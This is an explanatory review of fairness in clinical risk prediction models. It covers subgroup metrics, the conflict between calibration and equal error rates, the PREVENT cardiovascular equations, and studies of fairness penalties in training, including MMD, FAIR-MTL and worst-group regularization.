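# Fairness-aware training and subgroup calibration of clinical prediction models: methods, trade-offs and evidence

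## Clinical risk models and what it means for them to be fair

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will have a future event, such as a stroke within ten years. Doctors consult these models before ordering a biopsy, prescribing a drug or moving someone to intensive care. About 65% of US hospitals used such tools in 2023, according to an estimate in Neher and Wolfson's *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026).

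A model can perform well on average and still serve some patients worse than others. It may underestimate risk in one ethnic group, or miss a larger share of the women who later fall ill than of the men. Researchers look for such gaps across protected attributes such as race, ethnicity, sex or age, and they use "fairness" in a narrow statistical sense. Neher and Wolfson, for example, use "fair" as shorthand for no statistical evidence that performance differs between groups. Whether a difference harms anyone depends on how a clinic uses the model's score.

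Developers of well-known clinical risk models have rarely checked them for fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric.

### From patient record to prescription

Cardiovascular risk is a good running example because so much depends on a single number. In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 US cholesterol guideline. It recommends that doctors base decisions about statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, on the PREVENT equations.

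Developers of a model like this start from the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. They choose a mathematical form with adjustable weights, and a computer searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to what happened. Let xᵢ be the record of patient i, let yᵢ be 1 if that patient had the event and 0 if not, and let f(xᵢ) be the predicted probability. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the weights that minimise

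(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L is a penalty for being wrong. The usual choice is −log f(xᵢ) for a patient who had the event and −log(1 − f(xᵢ)) for one who did not. Groups appear nowhere in this sum. Every patient weighs the same, so a group that supplies 3% of the records supplies 3% of the terms.

PREVENT's developers built it from 25 data sets with more than 3 million people and tested it on another 21 of similar total size, according to *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*. It has separate equations for women and men and does not use race. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists the base version's inputs as age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, a measure of kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and current treatment for blood pressure or cholesterol.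 Suppose the model gives a 55-year-old man a risk score of 6%. If it is right about men like him, six in a hundred of them will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

A decision threshold then turns the score into an action. Under the new thresholds in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026), doctors should recommend cholesterol-lowering therapy at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, so they would recommend a statin to the man at 6%. Between 3% and 5%, they may reasonably offer therapy after talking it over with the patient.

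These thresholds make sense only for PREVENT. Its estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations, which it replaced, and trials show a net benefit from statins once the ten-year event rate reaches 3%, according to the pocket version of the guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). Older research on cardiovascular models used a higher threshold of 7.5% for intermediate risk, according to *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026). Using a threshold assumes that patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 5%. If that is true for one group but not for another, the same rule treats the two groups differently.

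### The basic measures

S is the risk score, t is the threshold, Y is the outcome (1 if the event happens) and A is the protected attribute. The decision Ŷ is 1, meaning the patient is flagged, when S is at or above t. The table gives the measures in words and in symbols, where the bar ∣ means "among patients with".

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share flagged among patients who have the event | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1) |
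| False-positive rate | Share flagged among patients who do not have it | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the event | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1) |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Chance that a random patient with the event outscores a random patient without it | P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ ∣ Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) |
| Calibration | Of patients with score s, a share s have the event | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s) = s |
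| Calibration within groups | The same, in each group separately | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s for every a |
| Demographic parity | Equal flagging rates | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) equal for every a |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true-positive rates | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) equal for every a |
| Equalized odds | Equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) equal for every a, for y = 0 and y = 1 |
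| Predictive parity | Equal PPV | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) equal for every a |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For patients followed over time, researchers use a similar measure, the concordance index or C statistic, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the earlier event had the higher score.

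Two models can discriminate almost equally well but be calibrated very differently. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, a validation study on Chinese patients, the Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT had similar concordance indices for men, 0.675 and 0.685. Yet the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated the men's ten-year risk by 35%, while PREVENT underestimated it by 29%. A doctor could use either model to judge which of two men was at higher risk, but the number of men treated at a 5% risk threshold would depend heavily on which model the doctor used.

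The same thing happens between groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. For heart attack and stroke, the C statistic was 0.80 in Asian patients, 0.78 in Hispanic patients and 0.76 in both Black and White patients. They also divided each group into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a line of observed against predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a steeper slope means more events than the model predicted. The slope was 1.03 for Hispanic patients, 1.08 for White patients, 1.21 for Black patients and 0.86 for Asian patients. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 0.71 for Filipinos to 1.01 for Asian Indians. Yan and colleagues conclude that the equations performed well across groups, and better than the ones they replaced. But these slopes can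 affect treatment decisions for patients near the 5% threshold. If the slope is used as a simple multiplier, which is rough because a fitted line also has an intercept, a Black patient with a score of 4.5% has a real risk of about 5.4%, and a Filipino patient with a score of 6% has a real risk of about 4.3%, so both scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Demographic parity does not take outcomes into account, which limits its use in medicine. If one group has a higher rate of heart attacks, a model that predicted heart attacks perfectly would flag that group more often and so violate the criterion. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt et al., 2016) defined equalized odds to avoid this problem. Equalized odds allows decision rates to differ between groups only because outcome rates differ, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

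"Calibration" has a second meaning in this literature. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish calibration within groups from a weaker, relative condition, which requires only that patients with the same score face the same risk whatever their group. A model that predicted twice every patient's true risk would meet the relative condition, but using it would still lead to too many statin prescriptions.

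### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In a hypothetical example, a model gives every patient in two groups of 1,000 a risk score of either 10% or 50%. Both scores are accurate in both groups, and the threshold is 30%. Group A has 800 patients at 10% and 200 at 50%, while group B has 500 at each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the event | 80 + 100 = 180 | 50 + 250 = 300 |
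| Patients who do not | 720 + 100 = 820 | 450 + 250 = 700 |
| Flagged at 30% | 200 | 500 |
| True-positive rate | 100/180 = 56% | 250/300 = 83% |
| False-positive rate | 100/820 = 12% | 250/700 = 36% |
| PPV | 100/200 = 50% | 250/500 = 50% |

The model's risk estimates are correct for every patient, given the information it has. Even so, 44% of group A patients who will have the event go untreated, compared with 17% in group B. Among patients who will not have the event, those in group B are three times as likely as those in group A to take a drug they don't need. These gaps exist only because a larger share of group B has the higher score.

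Flagging more patients in group A would not equalize the error rates. To raise the group's true-positive rate to 83%, a clinic would have to treat 500 of the 800 patients at 10% risk, chosen at random because the model gives them all the same score. This would catch 50 more events, but it would also mean treating 450 more people who would not have had one. Group A's false-positive rate would rise from 12% to 67%, compared with 36% in group B.

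Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is general. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the event, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The last two extend equal error rates to scores without a threshold. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same event rate.

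The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's event rate, v the average score of its members who have the event and u the average score of those who do not. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal its event rate, so

(1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to u = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − v).

If two groups share the same u and v but differ in p, both equations can hold only when v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the worked example, the event rates are 18% in group A and 30% in group B, so the averages differ. The value of v is 0.32 in group A and 0.43 in group B, and u is 0.15 and 0.24. The result holds however the score is computed, so it applies to a doctor's intuitive estimates as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can approximately satisfy the three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or event rates are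 nearly equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for decisions at a single threshold. The quantities in any one group obey

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR,

with FPR and TPR for the false- and true-positive rates. Hold PPV equal across two groups with different event rates, and the two error rates cannot both be equal. (The exceptions are trivial: the model flags nobody who has the event, or nobody who does not.) Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV, however. PPV averages over everyone above the threshold, so if some of group B's flagged patients had accurate scores of 90%, its PPV would rise above group A's with calibration intact.

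Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers replied that it was well calibrated. All these claims were correct, because the two groups reoffended at different rates in the data (51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants). By Chouldechova's equation, when these rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group.

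In medicine, event rates are rarely equal across groups. Among the patients studied by Yan and colleagues, 2.1% of Asian, 3.5% of Hispanic, 4.5% of White and 5.2% of Black patients had a heart attack, stroke or other atherosclerotic event during follow-up. Anyone building a cardiovascular model therefore has to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and neither theorem settles which to choose. The case for calibration is that a statin's benefit depends on a patient's risk, so equal scores should mean equal risk. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The case for equal error rates is that scores being right on average is little comfort to a patient who has a heart attack.

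### Where differences between groups come from

Different event rates between groups produce unequal error rates even when the model has no fault, as in the worked example. A difference in age alone can cause this, and the Asian patients in the Californian data were on average eight years younger than the White patients.

Other causes are real faults. A group may supply so few patients that the fitted weights mostly reflect everyone else. Asian and Hispanic people made up 3% and 5% of the data behind PREVENT, compared with 6% and 19% of the US population. Records may also be noisier or less complete for some patients. Yan and colleagues had to exclude 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible people because a cholesterol test, blood pressure reading or other input was missing. Most of those excluded were probably people who seldom see a doctor, in which case the evaluation left out many of the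 patients for whom the model could work worst.

Label bias is harder to detect. It arises when the recorded outcome reflects true health more accurately in one group than in another. For example, the algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019 used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Every measure in the first table except demographic parity compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to a biased label without any of these comparisons revealing the bias.

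Treatment can also distort measures of calibration. If doctors treat a patient because of a high risk score and the treatment prevents the event, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Neher and Wolfson note that when one group receives more treatment than another, this effect can look like a difference in calibration. They therefore compare the scores with estimates of what would have happened without treatment.

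How to reduce a disparity between groups depends on its cause. Collecting more records helps a group that had few, but it does not correct a biased label or remove a true difference in event rates.

### Ranking within a group and across groups

Comparing AUROC between groups is a common fairness check, but it can mislead badly. In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.72 in group A and 0.74 in group B, counting ties as half. If a fault in the model halved every score in group A, to 5% and 25%, nobody in that group would reach the 30% threshold any more, and all 180 of its members who will have the event would go untreated. The AUROC in group A would still be 0.72, because the order of scores within the group would not have changed.

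The within-group figure ignores comparisons between patients of different groups, a weakness that Pfohl and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Cross-group measures include these comparisons by calculating how often a patient with the event in one group outranks a patient without it in another. With the original, accurate scores, a group A patient with the event outranks a group B patient without it 60% of the time, while the reverse comparison gives 86%. The gap is large even though the model has no calibration error. Miscalibration and differences in event rates both affect cross-group ranking, and we can't tell from the number alone which one caused a gap.

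Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make cross-group ranking more practical in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Pairwise comparison of k groups yields k² numbers, whereas their group-level index gives one number per group, computed over all pairs in which at least one patient belongs to that group. They applied it to PREVENT, using a test set of 166,088 US patients, 1.8% of whom had an event. The within-group concordance index hardly varied by race (0.777 for Black, 0.776 for White and 0.769 for Asian patients), but the group-level index was higher for Asian patients (0.840) than for Black (0.765) or White (0.767) patients. The gap between privately and publicly insured patients was 0.104 on the within-group index and 0.186 on the group-level index.

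Several of these results, which had suggested a hidden disparity, reversed when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a yes-or-no outcome that ignored when the event happened. Asian patients had a higher group-level concordance than Black and White patients, but their group-level AUROC was lower (0.710, against 0.790 and 0.789). For publicly insured patients, the group-level figure had been worse than the within-group one (0.630 against 0.683) but was now much better (0.825 against 0.676). Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical", which understates the difference. Because the way the outcome is coded can determine whether a group does better or worse, neither figure is reliable enough to guide hospital decisions. The general warning about within-group AUROC still holds because it rests on arithmetic.

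### What the measures are worth in practice

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues published the fullest appraisal of fairness metrics so far. They screened 820 records published between 2014 and 2024, kept 42 studies and extracted 63 distinct metrics. Only 19 had an explicit health-care purpose, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. It is calculated by taking a model's true positives in a group and subtracting the false positives, weighted by their relative harm. Thirty-three of the metrics depend on a chosen threshold, which many studies set without a clinical reason.

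The reviewers' ratings are stricter than common practice. They rate comparing AUROC across groups "recommended if", on the condition that a calibration measure is reported with it. This condition answers much of the objection above, because a calibration check would have revealed the halved scores. Subgroup net benefit gets the same rating where there is a clear clinical rationale. So does demographic parity among patients who share legitimate risk factors, such as other illnesses. The reviewers rate plain demographic parity, equal opportunity and summary measures of calibration "use with caution", and for calibration they want a plot for every group. They rate equalized odds "inadvisable", despite its popularity, because there is no agreed way to combine two error rates into one number. They object less to reporting the two rates side by side. They also rate the cross-group AUROC measures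 "inadvisable", because these lack validation.

These grades are expert judgement, and Matos and colleagues call for simulations and patient data to support them. Some of their criticisms need no further evidence. Studies rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though estimates for the smallest groups are the least certain. Most examine one attribute at a time, which can hide how an intersectional subgroup, such as elderly Black women, fares. Matos and colleagues also doubt that equality should be the target, and would prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

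Another criticism is that parity in predictions is a poor guide to what happens to patients. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examine UTICalc, which estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish small children. A score of 2% or more leads to a urine sample by catheter. In 2022 its developers removed race as an input and added the duration of the fever and any history of infection. True-positive rates for Black and other children moved closer together. The expected value of the resulting decisions, which Anderson and colleagues derived from treatment costs, stayed at 0.950 overall, and the gap in expected value between the groups did not change significantly. This is limited evidence of no improvement, because the estimated gap more than halved, from 0.015 to 0.007, and the decisions they tallied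 came from only 292 children.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can act on a gap before, during or after training, a division that both Anderson and colleagues and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* use. Before training, they change the data, for instance by giving more weight to patients from small groups or sampling them more often. During training, they change the objective. They can add a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss, or train a second model, an adversary, to predict each patient's group from the score and penalize the first model when the adversary succeeds. After training, they can adjust the output without changing the model, which is called post-processing, either by recalibrating the scores in each group or by moving the decision threshold.

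Practical circumstances often determine the choice of method. Changing the data or the objective requires the training records and the freedom to refit the model. A hospital that has bought a closed product has neither, so it can only post-process the model's outputs. Post-processing requires enough local patients with known outcomes in every group, and any group-specific adjustment also requires the clinic to know and use each patient's group.

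## Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss

Standard training minimises average error over all patients, whatever their group. A developer who wants the groups to count can add a second term, so that the computer minimises

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λR.

The penalty R measures how far the model is from meeting a fairness criterion, and it equals zero when the model meets it. The developer chooses λ, the weight on R in the training loss. Setting λ to 0 gives standard training. A larger λ reduces R but usually increases prediction error.

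Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added an early penalty of this kind to logistic regression. Their R is the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, which is roughly how much the prediction helps in guessing a person's group. They showed why a penalty was needed with census data in which about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. In the predictions of a simple classifier trained on these data, the gap grew to 34 points. Removing gender from the inputs reduced it only to 28 points, because other inputs were correlated with gender. Researchers later compared the prejudice remover with reweighting in models of postpartum depression.

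### One training step

Neural networks learn in small steps, each on a random batch of patients. The model scores every patient in the batch, and the program computes the ordinary prediction loss. It then measures how much the scores differ between groups, multiplies the result by λ, and adds this penalty to the prediction loss. It works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the total, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

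The penalty has to compare groups by their scores, because a slight change in the model's weights rarely moves any patient across the decision threshold. The share of patients flagged would usually stay the same, so the training program couldn't tell which way to adjust the weights. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* avoids this problem by using "soft" error rates to train a model that reads electrocardiograms. The soft true-positive rate is the average score among patients who have the abnormality. If that average is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, the gap adds 0.2 to the penalty. The gap in average scores among patients without the abnormality counts equally, and the gap across all patients counts half as much.

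Any such penalty is noisy when a group is small. In the Stanford hospital data that Pfohl and colleagues used, Black patients make up 4% of patients, and about 6% of them return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A random batch of 512 patients contains about 20 Black patients, of whom about one returned. A penalty on true-positive rates would estimate the rate for Black patients from that one patient's score. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) sampled small groups more often in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, so that each group was equally represented in every batch.

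### Two ways to compare scores

The simpler penalty, R, is the sum of the squared differences between each group's mean score and the mean for all patients. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the mean scores were 18% and 30%, and the overall mean was 24%, so R = 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072.

Two groups can have the same mean score even when their individual scores are very different. Suppose everyone in one group scores 30%, while half of the other group scores 10% and half scores 50%. Both means are 30%, so a penalty on the difference between the means is zero. But at a threshold of 40%, a clinic would flag half of the second group and nobody in the first.

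Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives two scores s and s′ a similarity between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)²/l²),

where the width l determines how far apart two scores must be to count as different. For groups A and B,

MMD = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B.

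If the two distributions are the same, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, and the terms cancel. In the example with equal means and l = 0.1, the average similarity is 1 within the first group, 0.5 within the second and 0.02 between them. The MMD is about 1.46, so this penalty detects the difference that comparing the means misses.

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, tested a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty on census data. Their unpenalized model was 84.5% accurate, with a gap of 0.12 in false-positive rates between men and women. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. A simpler penalty on the correlation between score and group never got the gap below 0.02, even as accuracy fell to about 65%. The best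 kernel widths were close to the standard deviation of the scores.

The fairness criterion the penalty promotes depends on which patients are compared. Comparing the groups' predicted risks across all patients promotes demographic parity, while comparing them only among patients who had the event promotes equal opportunity. For equalized odds, the penalty is the sum of two comparisons, one among patients who had the event and one among those who did not. If the groups' distributions of predicted risk match fully in each comparison, the criterion holds at every threshold.

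In the earlier example, where the scores were perfectly calibrated in both groups, the mean-difference penalty is 0.0072 for demographic parity, 0.0066 for equal opportunity and 0.0110 for equalized odds. All three penalties would still push the model away from these calibrated scores, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates also arises during training.

### Penalized models of hospital outcomes

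Pfohl and colleagues ran the broadest test of these penalties on patient data. They used three US databases: 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million patients in Optum's insurance claims, and 26,170 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a Boston database. The Stanford models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days, while the Optum models predicted only the last two. The MIMIC-III models predicted two length-of-stay outcomes and two mortality outcomes. The protected attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age, except that the Optum data lacked race. In total, the study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

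For each of the 25 combinations, they trained neural networks with six penalties, each pairing one of two measures (mean difference or MMD) with one of three fairness criteria (demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds). They tried each penalty at ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10, which gives 1,500 penalized settings to compare with standard training.

Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model discriminated much better in some groups than in others, although its average calibration errors were small:

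| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUROC | Average overestimate of risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.2 |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.6 |

Calling 0.7 points "small" needs some qualification, since it is about an eighth of Black patients' actual readmission rate. The AUROC for Black patients is also uncertain. Pfohl and colleagues tested on a random tenth of the patients, which would include only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.09.

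The penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted. But with few exceptions, raising λ on the equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties steadily lowered performance in every group, including groups for which the model already performed poorly. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. The demographic parity penalties had more varied effects, with some doing as much damage as the others and some doing little. In one case, performance improved for a group. The AUROC for readmission among Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with λ at 3.6, although that gain could be chance given the number of patients.

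A penalty could also increase the violation it was meant to reduce. When Pfohl and colleagues penalized violations of equal opportunity between the sexes in the readmission model, the violation rose from 0.0056 without the penalty to 0.0069 at the highest λ. They do not explain the increase, but one possible reason is that the violation was measured differently in training and evaluation. The penalty used MMD to compare the logarithms of the scores on the training patients, whereas the reported violation is the earth mover's distance (the average amount by which scores would have to move for one distribution to match another) on new patients. The violation was also tiny to begin with, so there was little to remove.

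Improving one fairness criterion had unpredictable effects on others. The equal opportunity penalty increased violations of demographic parity for all three attributes in the model of hospital deaths, but it nearly eliminated violations across age groups in the model of readmission.

### Why strong penalties squeeze the scores together

A model that gives every patient the same score cannot separate high-risk from low-risk patients, but it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so its fairness penalty R is zero. The constant score with the lowest prediction loss is the average event rate. A heavily penalized model therefore tends to drift towards that score unless another way of matching the groups gives a lower total loss.

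The drift can begin well before λ is large. In the worked example, moving every score halfway to the overall average of 24% changes 10% to 17% and 50% to 37%, which cuts the mean-difference penalty by three quarters. The prediction loss hardly changes at first, because it is lowest when scores are accurate and its curve is flat near that minimum, but it rises faster as the scores move further. MMD also falls as the scores move closer together. When they all lie well within one kernel width of each other, every similarity is close to 1 and the sum is close to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

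Patients gain nothing from this kind of improvement. At a threshold of 30%, the clinic in the example would flag the same people as before, so the true-positive rates would still be 56% and 83%. But the scores would be wrong, because half of the patients given a score of 37% have the event.

Squeezing alone preserves the order of the scores, so it can't explain why AUROC fell. Equalized odds at every threshold requires the groups to have identical ROC curves, and hence the same AUROC. If the model can't improve its ranking of Black patients, it can meet this requirement only by ranking everyone else less well. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making things worse for the better-served group. Demographic parity doesn't require identical ROC curves. A model that has race among its inputs, as the Stanford one did, can shift a whole group's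 scores up or down without changing the order within the group. This probably explains why demographic parity penalties sometimes reduce performance so little.

The readmission model penalized for equal opportunity by age appears to have collapsed. At the highest λ, its AUROC dropped heavily in every age group, and its demographic parity violation fell from 0.041 to 0.0010 even though the penalty did not target demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the mean-difference and MMD penalties to chest X-ray models. At high λ, the gaps in true- and false-positive rates closed, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration error rose. No value of λ improved any performance measure for any group. When they instead chose λ by the AUROC of the worst-served group, the penalties were too weak to close the gaps.

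### Penalties, constraints and separate weights for each group

Pfohl and colleagues cautioned that penalties might overstate how much performance is lost by making a model fairer. Developers can instead use a constraint, setting the largest acceptable fairness violation and training the most accurate model within that limit. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that, on two non-medical data sets, constraints met their targets with little loss of accuracy, while penalties gave unpredictable results and reduced accuracy more.

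Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, used the records of 67,901 US primary care patients, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure in 2019. They compared Black, Asian and non-white Hispanic patients with White patients. The penalty for each group is the true-positive rate of White patients minus that of the group, computed from scores and weighted by a separate λ. The model does not use race as an input. They drew many random sets of λ values and kept the set with the best combined rating for accuracy and fairness.

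This penalty has a sign and keeps falling after the gap has closed, so an extreme λ would drive White patients' scores to 0 and everyone else's to 1, rather than squeezing all scores towards the average. In practice, it works like weighting patients. With a λ of 0.07 for Black patients alone, each Black patient who develops kidney failure would count about twice in training, and each White patient who develops it about 0.7 times.

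The best version cut the average gap in true-positive rates from 0.07 to 0.01, and accuracy stayed at 0.95. The gaps for Black and non-white Hispanic patients disappeared, but the gap for Asian patients fell only from 0.15 to 0.10. Other versions reduced the Asian gap to 0.02–0.04 but lowered the true-positive rate for all patients from 0.38 to 0.27–0.32. Only about 100 Asian patients developed kidney failure, so the estimates for that group are rough. The baseline figures also have an unexplained inconsistency. Nakamoto and colleagues' breakdown by race gives Black and White patients the same true-positive rate, 0.38, before any penalty, but their comparison of methods gives a gap of 0.06.

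The constrained models they tested for comparison were unusable. One closed every gap between groups but identified only 14% of the patients who developed kidney failure. Others identified 83% but had an accuracy of 0.40. This result does not show that constraints generally fail in medicine, because kidney failure is rare and the models used off-the-shelf settings of one software package. But the comparison does not yet support Pfohl and colleagues' hope that constraints could achieve fairness with less loss of performance. Accuracy and true-positive rates also don't directly measure what patients gain or lose, which earlier work on penalized models for statin decisions had measured more directly.

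Fairness penalties can also be added to models that predict survival time rather than a yes-or-no outcome. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* adds a penalty to a deep survival model to discourage it from relying on patterns closely correlated with the protected attribute.

### A separate output for each subgroup

In *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction*, Yuan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave each subgroup its own part of the model instead of forcing one set of scores to match across groups. Their method, FAIR-MTL, compresses each patient's age and gender into a few numbers and sorts patients into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar records. The clusters share the early layers of a neural network, but each has its own final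 layers. The loss gives more weight to patients from small clusters. The λ in the objective multiplies an ordinary penalty on large network weights, which helps to stop the final layers from overfitting small clusters. The objective has no fairness penalty in the sense used so far.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 2,059 patients with scoliosis who had spinal fusion surgery. The model predicted whether a patient would have no complications, one, two, or at least three. The equalized odds gap between age groups fell by two thirds compared with a plain neural network, but accuracy by group shows how that happened:

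| | Plain neural network | FAIR-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Equalized odds gap by age | 0.444 | 0.148 |
| Equalized odds gap by gender | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| Accuracy, women | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, men | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, ages 0–18 | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, ages 19–35 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, ages 36–50 | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy, ages 51 and over | 76.3% | 74.4% |

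With FAIR-MTL, accuracy fell in all four age groups, most in the group where it had been highest. It rose 1.4 points for women and fell 8.7 points for men. FAIR-MTL therefore evened out accuracy mostly by lowering it. A standard random forest with no fairness features had a slightly smaller gender gap (0.087), but its age gap was 0.380 and its AUROC was only 0.79.

It is also unclear which parts of the design help. Yuan and colleagues removed the components one at a time and concluded that each one reduces disparities, but their figures partly contradict this. Compared with the full model, the gender gap was smaller without the extra weight for small clusters (0.054), and the age gap was smaller without the shared layers (0.094). However, the age and gender figures in the test without shared layers are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

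Results looked more favourable in a second test, which used South Korean surgical records. Among patients aged 75 and over, AUROC rose from 0.81 with the plain network to 0.87 with FAIR-MTL, and it also rose in the other age groups. Yuan and colleagues call this external validation, but the outcome was death after surgery, so the test does not show whether the spinal model works in another hospital. They did not report calibration in either test. In the review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed (2026) points out that Yuan and colleagues evaluated only gender and age, which leaves the method's relevance to racial and ethnic fairness untested.

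### Penalizing the worst-served group

A hospital may want a model to be fair across age, sex and race at once, but a separate penalty for each quickly becomes unwieldy. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) pools all the groups into one list. In each training batch, the program finds the group whose diseased patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. The first group is at risk of missed diagnoses and the second of false alarms. Either group can change between batches, for example from women to patients over 60.

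The penalty then compares extremes. Ideally, even the lowest-scoring diseased patient in the first group would score above every healthy patient in the batch, and even the highest-scoring healthy patient in the second group would score below every diseased one. Comparing single patients would make training unstable, so Kurian and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, log Σ exp(ℓᵢ), where ℓ is the model's output before its conversion to a probability. The minimum has a matching formula. For missed diagnoses, the penalty is

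max(0, log Σ exp(ℓₙ) + log Σ exp(−ℓₘ)),

where n runs over all healthy patients in the batch and m over the diseased patients in the worst-served group. A mirror-image term covers false alarms.

The penalty is zero when the bracketed sum drops to zero, which is hard to achieve. With 30 healthy patients and 10 diseased ones, the two sets of outputs would have to be at least log(300), or 5.7, apart, which corresponds to scores of about 5% for all the healthy patients and 95% for all the diseased ones. This penalty therefore pushes scores towards the extremes, the opposite of the squeezing seen with MMD, and could easily make a model overconfident.

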